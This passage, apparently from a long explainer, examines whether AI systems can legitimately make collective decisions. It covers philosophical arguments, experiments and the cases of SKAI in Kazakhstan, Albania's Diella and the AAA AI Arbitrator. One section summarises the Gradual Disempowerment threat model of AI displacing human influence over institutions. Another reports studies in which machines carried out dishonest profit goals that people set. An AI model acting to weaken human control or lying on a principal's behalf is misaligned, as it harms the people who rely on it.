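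His example is how Amazon stocks some of its large warehouses. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products share a shelf, and workers need directions from the software to find anything. Everyone can understand that the purpose is to save space and time, but nobody could keep track of the stock without the software.

Danaher argues that a state that treats its citizens as equals cannot coerce them when they have only a rough understanding of how it decides. In his view, taxpayers must know more than that a program selects likely tax evaders for an audit. They need not understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors the program uses.

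The second premise is easier to dispute because it is not true of every system. Danaher argues that it usually holds because companies and governments keep their programs secret, machine-learning systems often produce answers that cannot be explained, and each new program runs on top of many others. None of these reasons applies to a published Borda count, in which members also take part by voting. His argument therefore strongly supports choosing simple public rules over opaque ones, but it gives little reason to reject automation altogether.

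Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the link between opacity and illegitimacy. He argues that when human rulers hide their reasons, this is wrong because of what follows from it, such as a breach of their duties or of the public's rights. An algorithm does not seem to have duties in the relevant sense, so he concludes that standards designed for human rulers apply to it with less force. This argument is unconvincing because the officials who install an algorithm do have duties, and they may breach them by adopting a procedure that nobody can explain.

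Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems. They can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, although programmers can build their own biases into the code. He considers several ways to keep people involved, from human review to merging people with machines. He doubts that any of them would be enough alone, but some combination might be.

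### Equally shared control

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports an objection to automated final decisions that would remain even if everyone understood the system. On his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A state also interferes with people, for example by taxing them, and it avoids dominating them only if they share control over it equally.

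Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, apply this to AI systems that combine people's opinions into one collective statement. They accept such systems as a way for the public to learn about itself, but not as a source of binding decisions. Their argument comes to this:

1. A democratic state requires a system of control in which citizens share equally.
2. Citizens cannot check that a language model has given each person's contribution equal weight.
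3. If they dispute the result, the model cannot answer for it.
4. A state that lets a language model make binding decisions therefore fails to give its citizens equal control.

With ballots, each person counts as one and everyone can see that everyone else knows this, whereas a language model weighs people's words through calculations that nobody can readily interpret. The third premise depends on what it means to answer for a decision. A court or a company can hold a consistent position, so people know what to expect and can object when it departs from that. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, and giving a reason today does not commit it to that reason tomorrow. Officials rationalise their decisions too, but they risk their reputations and jobs by doing so.

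The best reply is that the five members share equal control over whether the system decides at all, provided they adopted it by an equal vote and any three can revoke its authority. Many democracies treat their central banks in roughly this way, since voters do not control each change in interest rates. But the reply works only while the members can revoke the system's authority in practice, and it does not apply to the clinic's patients, who have no vote on the committee.

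Revel and Pénigaud object to the idea that an automated system could measure what people want better than voting does. Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* imagines such a system, a computer called Multivac that interviews a single voter and then determines who will govern. Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no exact collective will for the machine to find, because fair ways of combining the same preferences can give different results. A government that claimed to know precisely what the people want could also dismiss its opponents as resisting what they supposedly wanted themselves.

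### The duty to explain

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, people who hold power can exercise it legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those on whose behalf or authority they act. He starts from the premise that power over others always needs a justification, because it can restrict their freedom, place some people above others and take decisions away from the community. Whether a use of power is justified depends on its purpose, the procedure and the authority of the person using it, and the community cannot judge these without an explanation. So if the committee cannot explain its system's decisions, it lacks the right to impose them.

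The committee spends money on behalf of a whole town, so it owes an explanation to all residents as well as to the department that lost. Telling the department how to score better next year would not be enough, because residents would need to know what the system is meant to achieve, who chose that aim and whether the system stayed within its remit.

Some respectable human procedures give no reasons for their decisions. Many juries announce only a verdict, and voters never have to explain a secret ballot. Anyone who accepts these procedures cannot demand a reason for every decision. But people can explain why the jury or the majority was given the final decision and show that it followed the rules. A committee can do the same for a system that applies a published voting rule. Doing so is much harder for a language model that weighs the merits of each budget, since its stated reasons may not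 be the real ones.

### What a language model cannot do for people

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask what democracy is for and then whether large language models (LLMs) can help with it. They list six values. Democratic procedures affirm that people are equals, authorise those in power and hold them to account, and let citizens take part in public life. These procedures also reconcile opposing interests, change people's preferences through contact with one another, and draw on knowledge spread across the population.

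Their most general argument is that some values depend on people acting for themselves. If part of the value of politics lies in taking part, a machine that takes part in someone's place destroys that value, however accurate it is. Even if a model predicted all five members' votes perfectly, the members would learn nothing about one another and have no occasion to change their minds. They might also never hear the objection that leads somebody to propose a better budget.

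Lazar and Manuali also argue that procedures for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models cannot meet these requirements now and "arguably" never will. Officials can show the losers of a vote how the ballots produced the result. If a language model decides, the losers usually cannot reproduce the result or rule out tampering, so they have little reason to accept it. This objection is weaker than the one about participation, because better engineering, such as Hall's judge, which is fixed in advance, could answer at least part of it.

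Both arguments have less force when the system decides only after people have failed to agree. The committee could debate the budgets for a month, vote, and leave the decision to the system only if no budget won a majority. The members would then have taken part, though they might have less reason to compromise, as with arbitration. Taking part also matters less in some decisions, and few people would miss having a say in who gets a parking permit. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that equality and authorisation matter far more for the state's coercive power than for how chatbots converse. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but use them to help citizens find information and to moderate online discussion.

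### Good results and prior consent

Instrumentalists hold that a procedure is legitimate only because of its results. If an automated system kept more clinics open with the same money, they would ask why patients should suffer so that committee members can take part in the decision. This is a fair question, and it is hardest to answer where people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it.

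Danaher rejects pure instrumentalism, the view that only results matter, because it could justify mistreating witnesses if that produced more accurate verdicts. He also rejects the view that only the procedure matters, because it could justify a respectful process that predictably led to disaster. He prefers a mixed view in which both count. On this view, very good results can outweigh the objections about understanding and participation. A group might reasonably accept an opaque system that prevents many deaths but refuse one that only shortens meetings.

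The five members disagree about what counts as a good result, and producing good results doesn't settle who decides that. Deferring to superior judgment raises another problem. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a legitimate authority depends on people's continuing permission. If everyone believes that a system is far wiser than they are, nobody seems qualified to withdraw that permission, and deference becomes blind.

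Prior consent is a different justification, and arbitration relies on it. If all five members agree to accept the system's choice, member 5 cannot object merely because the choice turns out to be B. Revel and Pénigaud answer that consent must be informed, and that people cannot commit to something they do not understand. This seems too strict as a general rule. Patients consent to operations they could not perform or fully explain. They need to know what could happen, how likely it is, what the alternatives are and how to withdraw. The members could learn most of this about a system by testing it on past budgets.

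A more serious limit of consent is that it binds only the people who gave it. The departments, next year's members and the town's residents did not agree to the delegation. Consent is therefore a good basis for delegation in a club or a contract, where everyone can refuse to join, but a poor one in a state.

### Who is responsible

Suppose the system adopts a budget that closes a clinic and a patient dies as a result. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. His argument has the following form:

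1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns its own rules.
3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be blamed if the weapon chose to commit a war crime. Since he thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

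The first premise is too strict. A driver who races through a town is to blame for hitting someone, even though he could not have predicted whom. Similarly, the members may be to blame for adopting a system without testing it, the vendor for hiding its failures, and the operator for ignoring a warning. Each of them could control their own conduct, and together they may account for most of the blame that seemed to be missing. Assigning that blame requires records of who did what, because without them each participant can blame another.

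Sometimes a patient will die even though everyone acted carefully. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a good surgeon loses a patient during a risky operation. Such a death is tragic, but it does not necessarily leave a gap in responsibility. There is more reason for concern if an institution uses automation to make more of its harms look like accidents.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed another remedy in 2015, again for weapons. A sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. The committee's chair could sign such an undertaking, which would give the patient's family somebody to question and give the chair a strong reason to have the system tested. But volunteering for blame does not make a person guilty. If the chair had no power to stop the system, she would be a scapegoat with a signed form. (The law can also make someone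 pay for harm without blaming them, which is a matter of liability rather than guilt.)

The person nearest to the machine may become a scapegoat without agreeing to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A treasurer who has 30 seconds to approve each of the system's payments is in this position.

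### Do people shift blame to machines?

Delegating a decision to another person can shift the blame. In a 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one member of a group of four could divide money equally, 5 each, or take 9 for himself and give 9 to a second member, leaving 1 each for the other two. He could also let the second member choose between these divisions. The other two could then pay to punish them. When the second member chose the unequal division, the other two punished mainly him and largely spared the member who had delegated the choice.

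In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars driven jointly by a person and a machine. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human driver. This fits Elish's worry that the person supervising a system will be blamed for its failures, although a finding about car crashes may not apply to collective decisions such as budgets.

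Delegation can also make people more willing to act dishonestly. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, many of whom rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it. When they could only set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 per cent chose complete honesty.

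People who set a goal could ask for profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it, without telling anyone to lie. A budget committee could similarly instruct its system to "maximise savings" and then discover that it had closed a clinic no member would have voted to close. The participants acted alone and for their own gain, so the effect may be smaller in a committee whose members have to agree on the instruction in public. The risk is still a good reason to prefer specific instructions to a vague goal.

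### What makes losers accept a decision

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* tested whether AI could increase it. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and sought a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants. After each vote, they saw a decision that went against them.

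The experiment varied two things. Ninety participants had earlier talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on these topics. Before learning the result, 86 saw a display that placed each person on a scale by how strongly a language model predicted, from the interviews, that they supported the proposal. These participants had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could read and hear excerpts about those people's experiences. Some participants had both the interview and the display, and 47 had neither.

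The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the adjustment for people who had both.

| Outcome | Display alone | Interview alone | Adjustment for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the decisions | 0.77 (0.47 to 1.07) | 0.19 (−0.12 to 0.50) | −0.32 (−0.74 to 0.11) |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 (0.41 to 1.01) | 0.19 (−0.11 to 0.50) | −0.53 (−0.95 to −0.11) |
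| Would abide by the decisions | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | 0.11 (−0.20 to 0.42) | −0.23 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| Felt heard | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.54) | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.76) | −0.20 (−0.56 to 0.15) |

The display clearly increased trust and understanding. The evidence that it made people more willing to abide by the decisions is weak, because the effect only just differs from zero and none of the five questions used to measure it showed a significant effect at the 5 per cent level after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants also did not have to obey any of the decisions. Those who saw the display rated others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but they were no more willing to interact with them, and their support for the policies hardly changed.

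The interview made people feel heard but barely increased their trust. It also weakened the display's effect, which for trust was only about 0.18 among those interviewed. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, an institution that asks people for long submissions and then decides against them may gain less goodwill than it expects.

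The researchers staged the votes, fixing each result in advance and selecting the profiles in the display so that average support matched it. One participant thought the percentages might be false, but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but they were not a representative selection. The display therefore increased people's trust in a rigged result, which is a clear reason not to treat perceived legitimacy as proof of moral legitimacy.

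The experiment also did not test whether people accept decisions by AI, because the screen presented every outcome as a majority vote. In 22 follow-up interviews, participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions but not to make the final decision, particularly when the stakes were high. Some also found majority rule an inadequate explanation. One objected, "That's not a reason," because it did not address whether the policy was good for business.

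### Human and automated deciders compared

General polls suggest that most people do not want machines to govern them. According to *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020), a 2019 poll by IE University in Spain found that 25 per cent of Europeans favoured letting algorithms run their countries. That share is surprisingly large for such a radical proposal, and it may reflect people's opinion of their politicians as much as their opinion of algorithms.

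Experiments can change who decides while keeping everything else the same. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) compared decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, and by the two together in an online experiment with 572 people. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and the results, but tended to see a system that decided by itself as illegitimate. A human role therefore seems to matter a good deal to perceived legitimacy, although people might also be satisfied with an official who signs everything the system proposes.

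Public acceptance also depends on the type of decision. In a 2020 study, Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands. Respondents worried about the risks of automated decisions in general and had mixed views on their fairness. But when given specific decisions in the media, health care and the courts, they often rated the AI as highly as a human expert or higher. A poll about algorithms "running the country" may therefore be a poor guide to whether people would accept one that decides parking appeals.

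Courts are a demanding test of automated decisions because people expect a judge to listen to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, a 2022 article by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants rated the fairness of legal proceedings described to them. They rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision. In some comparisons, participants rated an AI court with these features as no less fair than a human court without them.

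Unexpectedly, the gap seemed to come mainly from doubts about whether the AI would decide accurately and consider the case thoroughly, and less from a belief that only a human could understand the parties. If that is right, some of the resistance could fade as people see evidence of accurate decisions. But participants were reading about someone else's case, and none of these experiments observed people who had lost their own home or job because of a machine's decision, who may react differently.

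### Institutions that no longer need people

The objections so far concern one decision or one decider. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise from thousands of delegations, each of them reasonable. They argue that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do most of what people do, institutions will need people less, and if it also takes over decisions, people will influence institutions less. Institutions would then gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI system ever seized power or disobeyed its operator.

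States that live on oil revenue give some idea of how automation could weaken people's influence over institutions. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to educate them or listen to them, and many such governments do neither very well. Competition could speed up the process, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to a faster rival that does not. Each company therefore has a reason to automate, even if all would prefer that none did. Changes in one area could also weaken the protection that another provides. Companies that depend less on workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that depend less on taxpayers might agree more readily.

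The argument's most doubtful premise is that institutions serve people mainly because the institutions need those people. Many states pay generous pensions to people who will never work again, and animal welfare laws protect creatures with no bargaining power. Defenders can reply that pensioners vote, and that their votes count because officials and soldiers would refuse to help a government that ignored those votes. If machines did the work of officials and soldiers, the votes might be easier to ignore. The animal example supports both sides, since the same societies that pass welfare laws also run factory farms.

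Another objection is that people could use AI to defend their interests. They could own shares in the companies that profit from it, and an AI assistant could read every new law and warn them about the harmful ones. This might work well if people acted before they had lost much influence. But ownership is very unequal, property rights depend on the state continuing to enforce them, and a warning helps only people who can act on it.

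It is also unclear how fast this would happen, or whether governments would let it continue. Governments have restrained competition before when its results became unacceptable, for example by banning child labour. Kulveit and colleagues offer a theory and historical comparisons, not a measured trend, and they call for ways to track how much influence people still have. For a single committee, the argument matters most where the members and staff no longer depend on the services they fund. Five members whose families use the clinic have a reason to notice when the system's budgets get worse, and they will probably revoke its authority sooner than members whose families don't use it.

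## Boards, governments and tribunals that have tried it

Kazakhstan has made an AI system a board director and Albania has made one a minister, positions in which a person can vote or sign. In American construction arbitration, a system called the AI Arbitrator drafts awards. In practice, people seem to have kept final authority in all three cases, although the titles of director, minister and arbitrator suggest otherwise. The evidence for this is least clear in Kazakhstan, where the system's announced authority included a vote.

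### A seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns large stakes in the country's oil, mining, railway, telecommunications and power companies. The Government is its only shareholder and elects its directors. On 26 September 2025 the Government elected an AI system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), to the board. A few days later the fund presented SKAI to the country's president and announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI was an independent board member "with voting rights".

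SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's archive. It runs on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

At SKAI's first meeting, in October 2025, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent to 721 billion tenge under 7,227 contracts. It also forecast that a locomotive deal would take purchases for the whole year well above the plan. A member of staff could have presented the same figures. The account describes SKAI as able to generate recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, but mentions no vote by SKAI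 or anyone else.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election in 2025. A note attributes members' absences to "objective reasons" but does not explain why SKAI missed a meeting. The report also states that the board decides by simple majority, but its attendance table does not show how anyone voted, and no public record seems to show SKAI voting for or against anything.

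Later descriptions of SKAI are more modest. *Board of Directors*, in Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, counts SKAI among eight board members but not among the four independent directors. The fund's *Annual Report 2025* calls it a "digital Board member" and "a new tool" for improving corporate governance.

The fund's railway company used the most careful wording, in a draft Hong Kong filing. According to HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, the Government appointed SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", to make the board more transparent and improve its decisions. The sentence does not mention a vote. Lawyers normally check such filings closely, so the omission may be deliberate. But a draft can change, and the fund does not appear to have withdrawn its original claim. SKAI may have a vote that nobody has reported, or its voting rights may be largely ceremonial.

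### What SKAI's vote could change

If SKAI's vote counts, its importance depends on how many people are on the board. The board had six human members from SKAI's election until 20 December 2025, when a seventh joined. With six people voting, SKAI would have decided any three-to-three split. With seven, SKAI could instead cause a tie by voting against a proposal that four people supported and three opposed. Under a simple-majority rule, the proposal would then fail unless the chair had a casting vote.

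Even then, SKAI would have a vote but not the final decision, because the human directors could outvote it whenever enough of them agreed. According to the Hong Kong filing, the Government can also end any director's term early, so the shareholder that created SKAI's seat could revoke it with one decision.

SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The board's job is to oversee the fund's management, but management is developing AI assistants under the same name. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes more than 35 of them, for work such as finance, procurement and investment, and sets a target of making up to 70 per cent of decisions with AI support within two years. If the same software helps managers prepare a proposal and the board judge it, one error could pass through both stages. That would weaken the separation between proposing and approving that Fama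 and Jensen emphasised. It is unclear how far the fund keeps the two uses apart.

### Can software be a director?

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to serve on a board of directors. This rule probably applies to the fund Samruk-Kazyna, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), a lawyer's analysis for investors. A special statute governs the fund, but the general company law applies wherever that statute has no different rule, and the statute does not specify who can be a director.

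When an association of minority shareholders raised the problem, the fund replied that, under its own statute, the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. That provision does not specify whom the shareholder may elect. Ospanov points out that if it overrode the general law's requirements, one could ask whether the Government could also elect a company as a director. Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow that.

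Even if the appointment were valid, the board would have to find a lawful way for SKAI to act. Directors may not delegate their functions to others, but someone must load SKAI's documents, arrange its participation in meetings and sign any written ballot for it. A court might treat that person as exercising the director's powers. This is a practical problem because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, in which directors return ballots instead of gathering. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether it would count towards the quorum, the minimum number of ballots needed for a valid decision.

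These doubts could affect large bond issues and the purchase or sale of stakes of 10 per cent or more in other companies, all of which the board approves. Ospanov therefore suggests that investors ask for a written promise of compensation if a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's participation.

The legal objection is strong, but it may never reach a judge because few people could bring such a case. A director can challenge a decision if they missed the meeting or voted against it, and a shareholder can if it harms the shareholder's or the company's rights or interests. The fund's only shareholder is the Government, which chose SKAI, and a director who went to court could lose their seat.

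International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, avoided most of the difficulties of appointing an AI system as a director by creating the position of AI observer for a system called Aiden Insight. The system follows board discussions and offers analysis and recommendations. Because it is an observer, it does not need to qualify as a director, and the company does not have to explain who votes on its behalf.

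### A minister without a signature

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents from the portal carried its digital seal, according to a government web page quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

On 12 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet as minister for artificial intelligence. He said it would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption", as Naharnet's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* reports. He argued that AI would leave officials less discretion over who won a contract, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

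The two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama as Prime Minister and the other appointing his cabinet, did much less than the announcement suggested. They made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the President's office explained that the first decree appointed only the Prime Minister and gave him this extra function.

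Rama relied on the same reading when Diella's avatar addressed parliament. He gave it part of his speaking time because, he said, the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). The speech included a complaint that being called unconstitutional had hurt Diella.

The Constitutional Court later described Diella as an instrument for processing public procurement data faster and more efficiently, with the aim of preventing unlawful conduct. That description could cover sorting files or scoring bids. The government's usage figures cover interactions and documents, not tenders, so they do not show whether Diella has influenced a contract. If Diella ranked the bids and an official always approved its ranking, the official would have formal authority, but Diella might have real authority.

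### Why the court dismissed the challenge

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the President had created a new ministerial structure and given the Prime Minister responsibilities with no basis in the constitution or statute. They also argued that only a real person could be a minister, because an algorithm cannot answer to the public. The court dismissed their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

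The court considered several possible grounds for hearing the case on Diella's appointment and rejected each of them (Radio Nacional, 2026). It therefore did not rule on whether the appointment was constitutional.

The deputies had asked for abstract review, in which the court examines a general rule without a dispute about a particular person. The court held that the passages about Diella were not general rules, because they concerned one identified person, the Prime Minister, and did not by themselves create new powers or state structures.

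The court then considered the claim that the President had intruded on the powers of other institutions. This might have been a dispute over constitutional powers, but the court held that the deputies could not bring one because they had not identified a power belonging directly to them that the President had infringed.

Finally, the court considered whether Diella met the requirements for a minister and found that the decrees had not appointed it to the cabinet or to any constitutional office. The court reasoned that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to Diella because it is a computer program with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal liability of its own, according to extracts from the judgment in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren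 virtuale* (2026).

This part of the court's reasoning is almost circular. The deputies complained that Diella could not be a minister because it was not a person, and the court gave the same fact as its reason for not applying the rules for ministers. That makes sense if the title has no legal effect, as the court says, but it leaves the government free to keep using the title. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports that Diella's appointment and operation remain in force.

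### What the judges said about AI and public power

The court did not decide the merits, but it set out principles for the use of AI by public bodies. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes it as holding that using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" a public power. The court reasoned that public powers come from the constitution and statutes, which assign them to particular bodies and officials. A minister does not change that assignment by starting to use a program.

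By this reasoning, if Diella selected a contract, the decision would still legally belong to the official or body with the power to award it, and that official or body would be responsible for any mistake. The court added that officials cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid accountability. The principle establishes who must answer for the decision, but it does not ensure that they have examined the bids.

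The court also required a clear and predictable legal basis for using AI in public decisions, especially where the results affect people's rights. Institutions must provide human oversight, protect personal data and guard against discrimination. They must also be able to suspend a system if somebody might manipulate its data. These requirements would rule out a procurement system that nobody could stop. But the court could have dismissed the case without them, so it is uncertain how strictly later courts will apply them.

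One judge agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court had gone too far. In this judge's view, the request failed as soon as the court found that the decrees contained no general rules, and the court should not have examined other kinds of claim that the deputies had not made. The judge added that doing so could prevent people from bringing those claims properly later, because courts do not normally reopen questions they have already decided.

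Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case on its merits and struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. In their view, a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, so an AI system cannot perform the role. They also argued that presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the laws on how the government is organised, so the title was not only a matter of politics or image.

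The majority and the dissenters seem to agree that Diella cannot exercise a minister's powers, but they disagree about whether calling it a minister has enough legal effect for the court to intervene. The dissenters have a good point about the public, since a company that loses a tender may not know that the minister in the announcement has no legal powers. The majority's approach helpfully makes clear that the company's complaint is against a human official.

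### The people behind Diella

By May 2026, senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, were under investigation on suspicion of rigging tenders. 小川 (2026), in *ＡＩの閣僚入りは合憲か違憲か、アルバニア憲法裁が審理を開始*, describes this as a separate corruption case. Because the case is separate and the officials were only under suspicion, the investigation is not evidence that Diella produced corrupt results, but it adds to doubts about whether automation can keep corruption out of procurement.

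The opposition called on Rama to resign. He refused and said AKSHI had saved citizens more than €600 million and over 7,000 years of time by moving services online. Even if those figures are right, they don't show whether tenders were run honestly.

The actor Anila Bisha has also sued over Diella's use of her face and voice. She says she agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant but not for a minister, and has asked a court to suspend Diella until the case ends. The government calls the claim unfounded. If she succeeds, the government could presumably give the same software a different face, so the case threatens the minister's public image more than its work in procurement.

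Rama once joked at a conference in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". As Prime Minister, he is legally responsible for the system's operation, which makes it a weak check on his own government's contracts.

### From the parties' files to the arbitrator's signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a major provider of private dispute resolution, introduced its AI Arbitrator in late 2025. It began with construction disputes that the parties argue entirely through documents. These cases suit a language model better than most because a human arbitrator would also work from the written file.

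Both parties must first agree to use the system. They submit their arguments and evidence, which the system organises into a summary of the claims. The parties can check and correct this summary before the analysis continues. This is a useful safeguard, because a contractor will notice a missing invoice more quickly than an outsider would. It offers less protection against a mistake in the legal reasoning, which comes later.

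The system next analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. Despite its name, the AI Arbitrator is an adviser, because nothing binds the parties until the human issues the award.

How much the human arbitrator contributes depends on how thoroughly they review the draft. The AAA promotes the service as faster and cheaper than ordinary arbitration, but the savings figures come from the AAA itself, which has an interest in selling the service. Some of the savings could come from organising documents, which takes time but requires little judgment. If some come from the arbitrator reading less of the file, a bad draft would also be harder to notice.

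The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which shows a party how the system might decide its case but does not produce a binding award. The prediction will be less reliable if the other side's evidence is missing or if the human arbitrator often changes the system's drafts.

### When a human signature is not enough

A court can annul an arbitration award even if a human arbitrator signed it. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360), the Superior Court of Quebec annulled a human arbitrator's award that relied on invented legal authorities. ARIHQ represents operators of residential care homes, and Santé Québec is the agency that runs the province's public health services.

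Language models are known to invent citations, and can give convincing names to judgments that do not exist. In this case, though, the decider was not automated, since a person served as arbitrator and issued the award. The case shows that having a human make the final decision gives only limited protection. If the arbitrator does not check the cited authorities, the parties may get neither a careful human judgment nor a valid award.

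A similar award might be harder to overturn in an American arbitration. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for corruption or fraud, for evident bias, for misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. An error of law is not normally enough. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to these grounds by contract, so two companies that wanted an automated arbitrator could not agree to have a federal court correct its legal mistakes under the Act.

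*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how a losing party might try to fit the use of AI into these grounds. LaPaglia, a consumer, lost his claims against the video game company Valve in arbitration. In 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. He argued that an arbitrator who hands the decision to AI exceeds his powers, because the parties had agreed to have a human decide their case.

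Under this argument, an award decided by a machine would be defective even if it were excellent. Proving that a machine made the decision is difficult. LaPaglia's evidence included statements in the award that he said had no basis in the record, and a remark by the arbitrator about having used ChatGPT to write an article. His side also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written, which is poor evidence because such tools cannot reliably identify AI text. These were allegations by the losing party, and even if they were true, a court would have to decide how much assistance amounts to delegation. Asking a model who should win is much closer to delegation than using it to check grammar, which is presumably harmless.

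### Awards with no human arbitrator

LaPaglia complained that he had not agreed to arbitration by a machine. Parties could avoid that objection by expressly choosing an automated arbitrator, but Evans argues that the award would be unenforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act if no human took part in making it.

The wording of the Act gives this argument some support. Congress passed it in 1925 and did not define "arbitrator", but several provisions are written as if the arbitrator is a person. For example, arbitrators can be guilty of misconduct and must sign a witness summons. It is unclear what would make a program corrupt rather than badly designed or hacked. If courts could not apply these safeguards to software, the losing party would have less protection than Congress intended.

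On the other side, the Act's main purpose is to make courts enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Unlike French law on domestic arbitration, which allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, the Act does not expressly require a human. Two companies that deliberately chose a machine could therefore argue that refusing to enforce its award would defeat their agreement. The argument is reasonable, but relying on it would carry considerable risk. The losing party would have every reason to raise the objection, and a dispute the companies had hoped to settle cheaply could become a lawsuit about the meaning of a 1925 statute.

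The AAA avoids most of this risk by using a human arbitrator. A court could apply the Act's rules on bias and misconduct even to an arbitrator who rarely changed a draft, although one who signed drafts without reading them would invite an argument like LaPaglia's.

An automated decision can be final in practice, even if no court would enforce it, when a company's software holds the disputed money and pays it out automatically, as on some betting platforms. The winner does not need a court's help, and the loser has to sue to get the money back.

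## Holding an automated decider to account

Anyone who wants to challenge an automated decision, such as a payout, must first work out who has to answer for it, whether or not they go to court. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, and it need not be the body that gave the actor its power.

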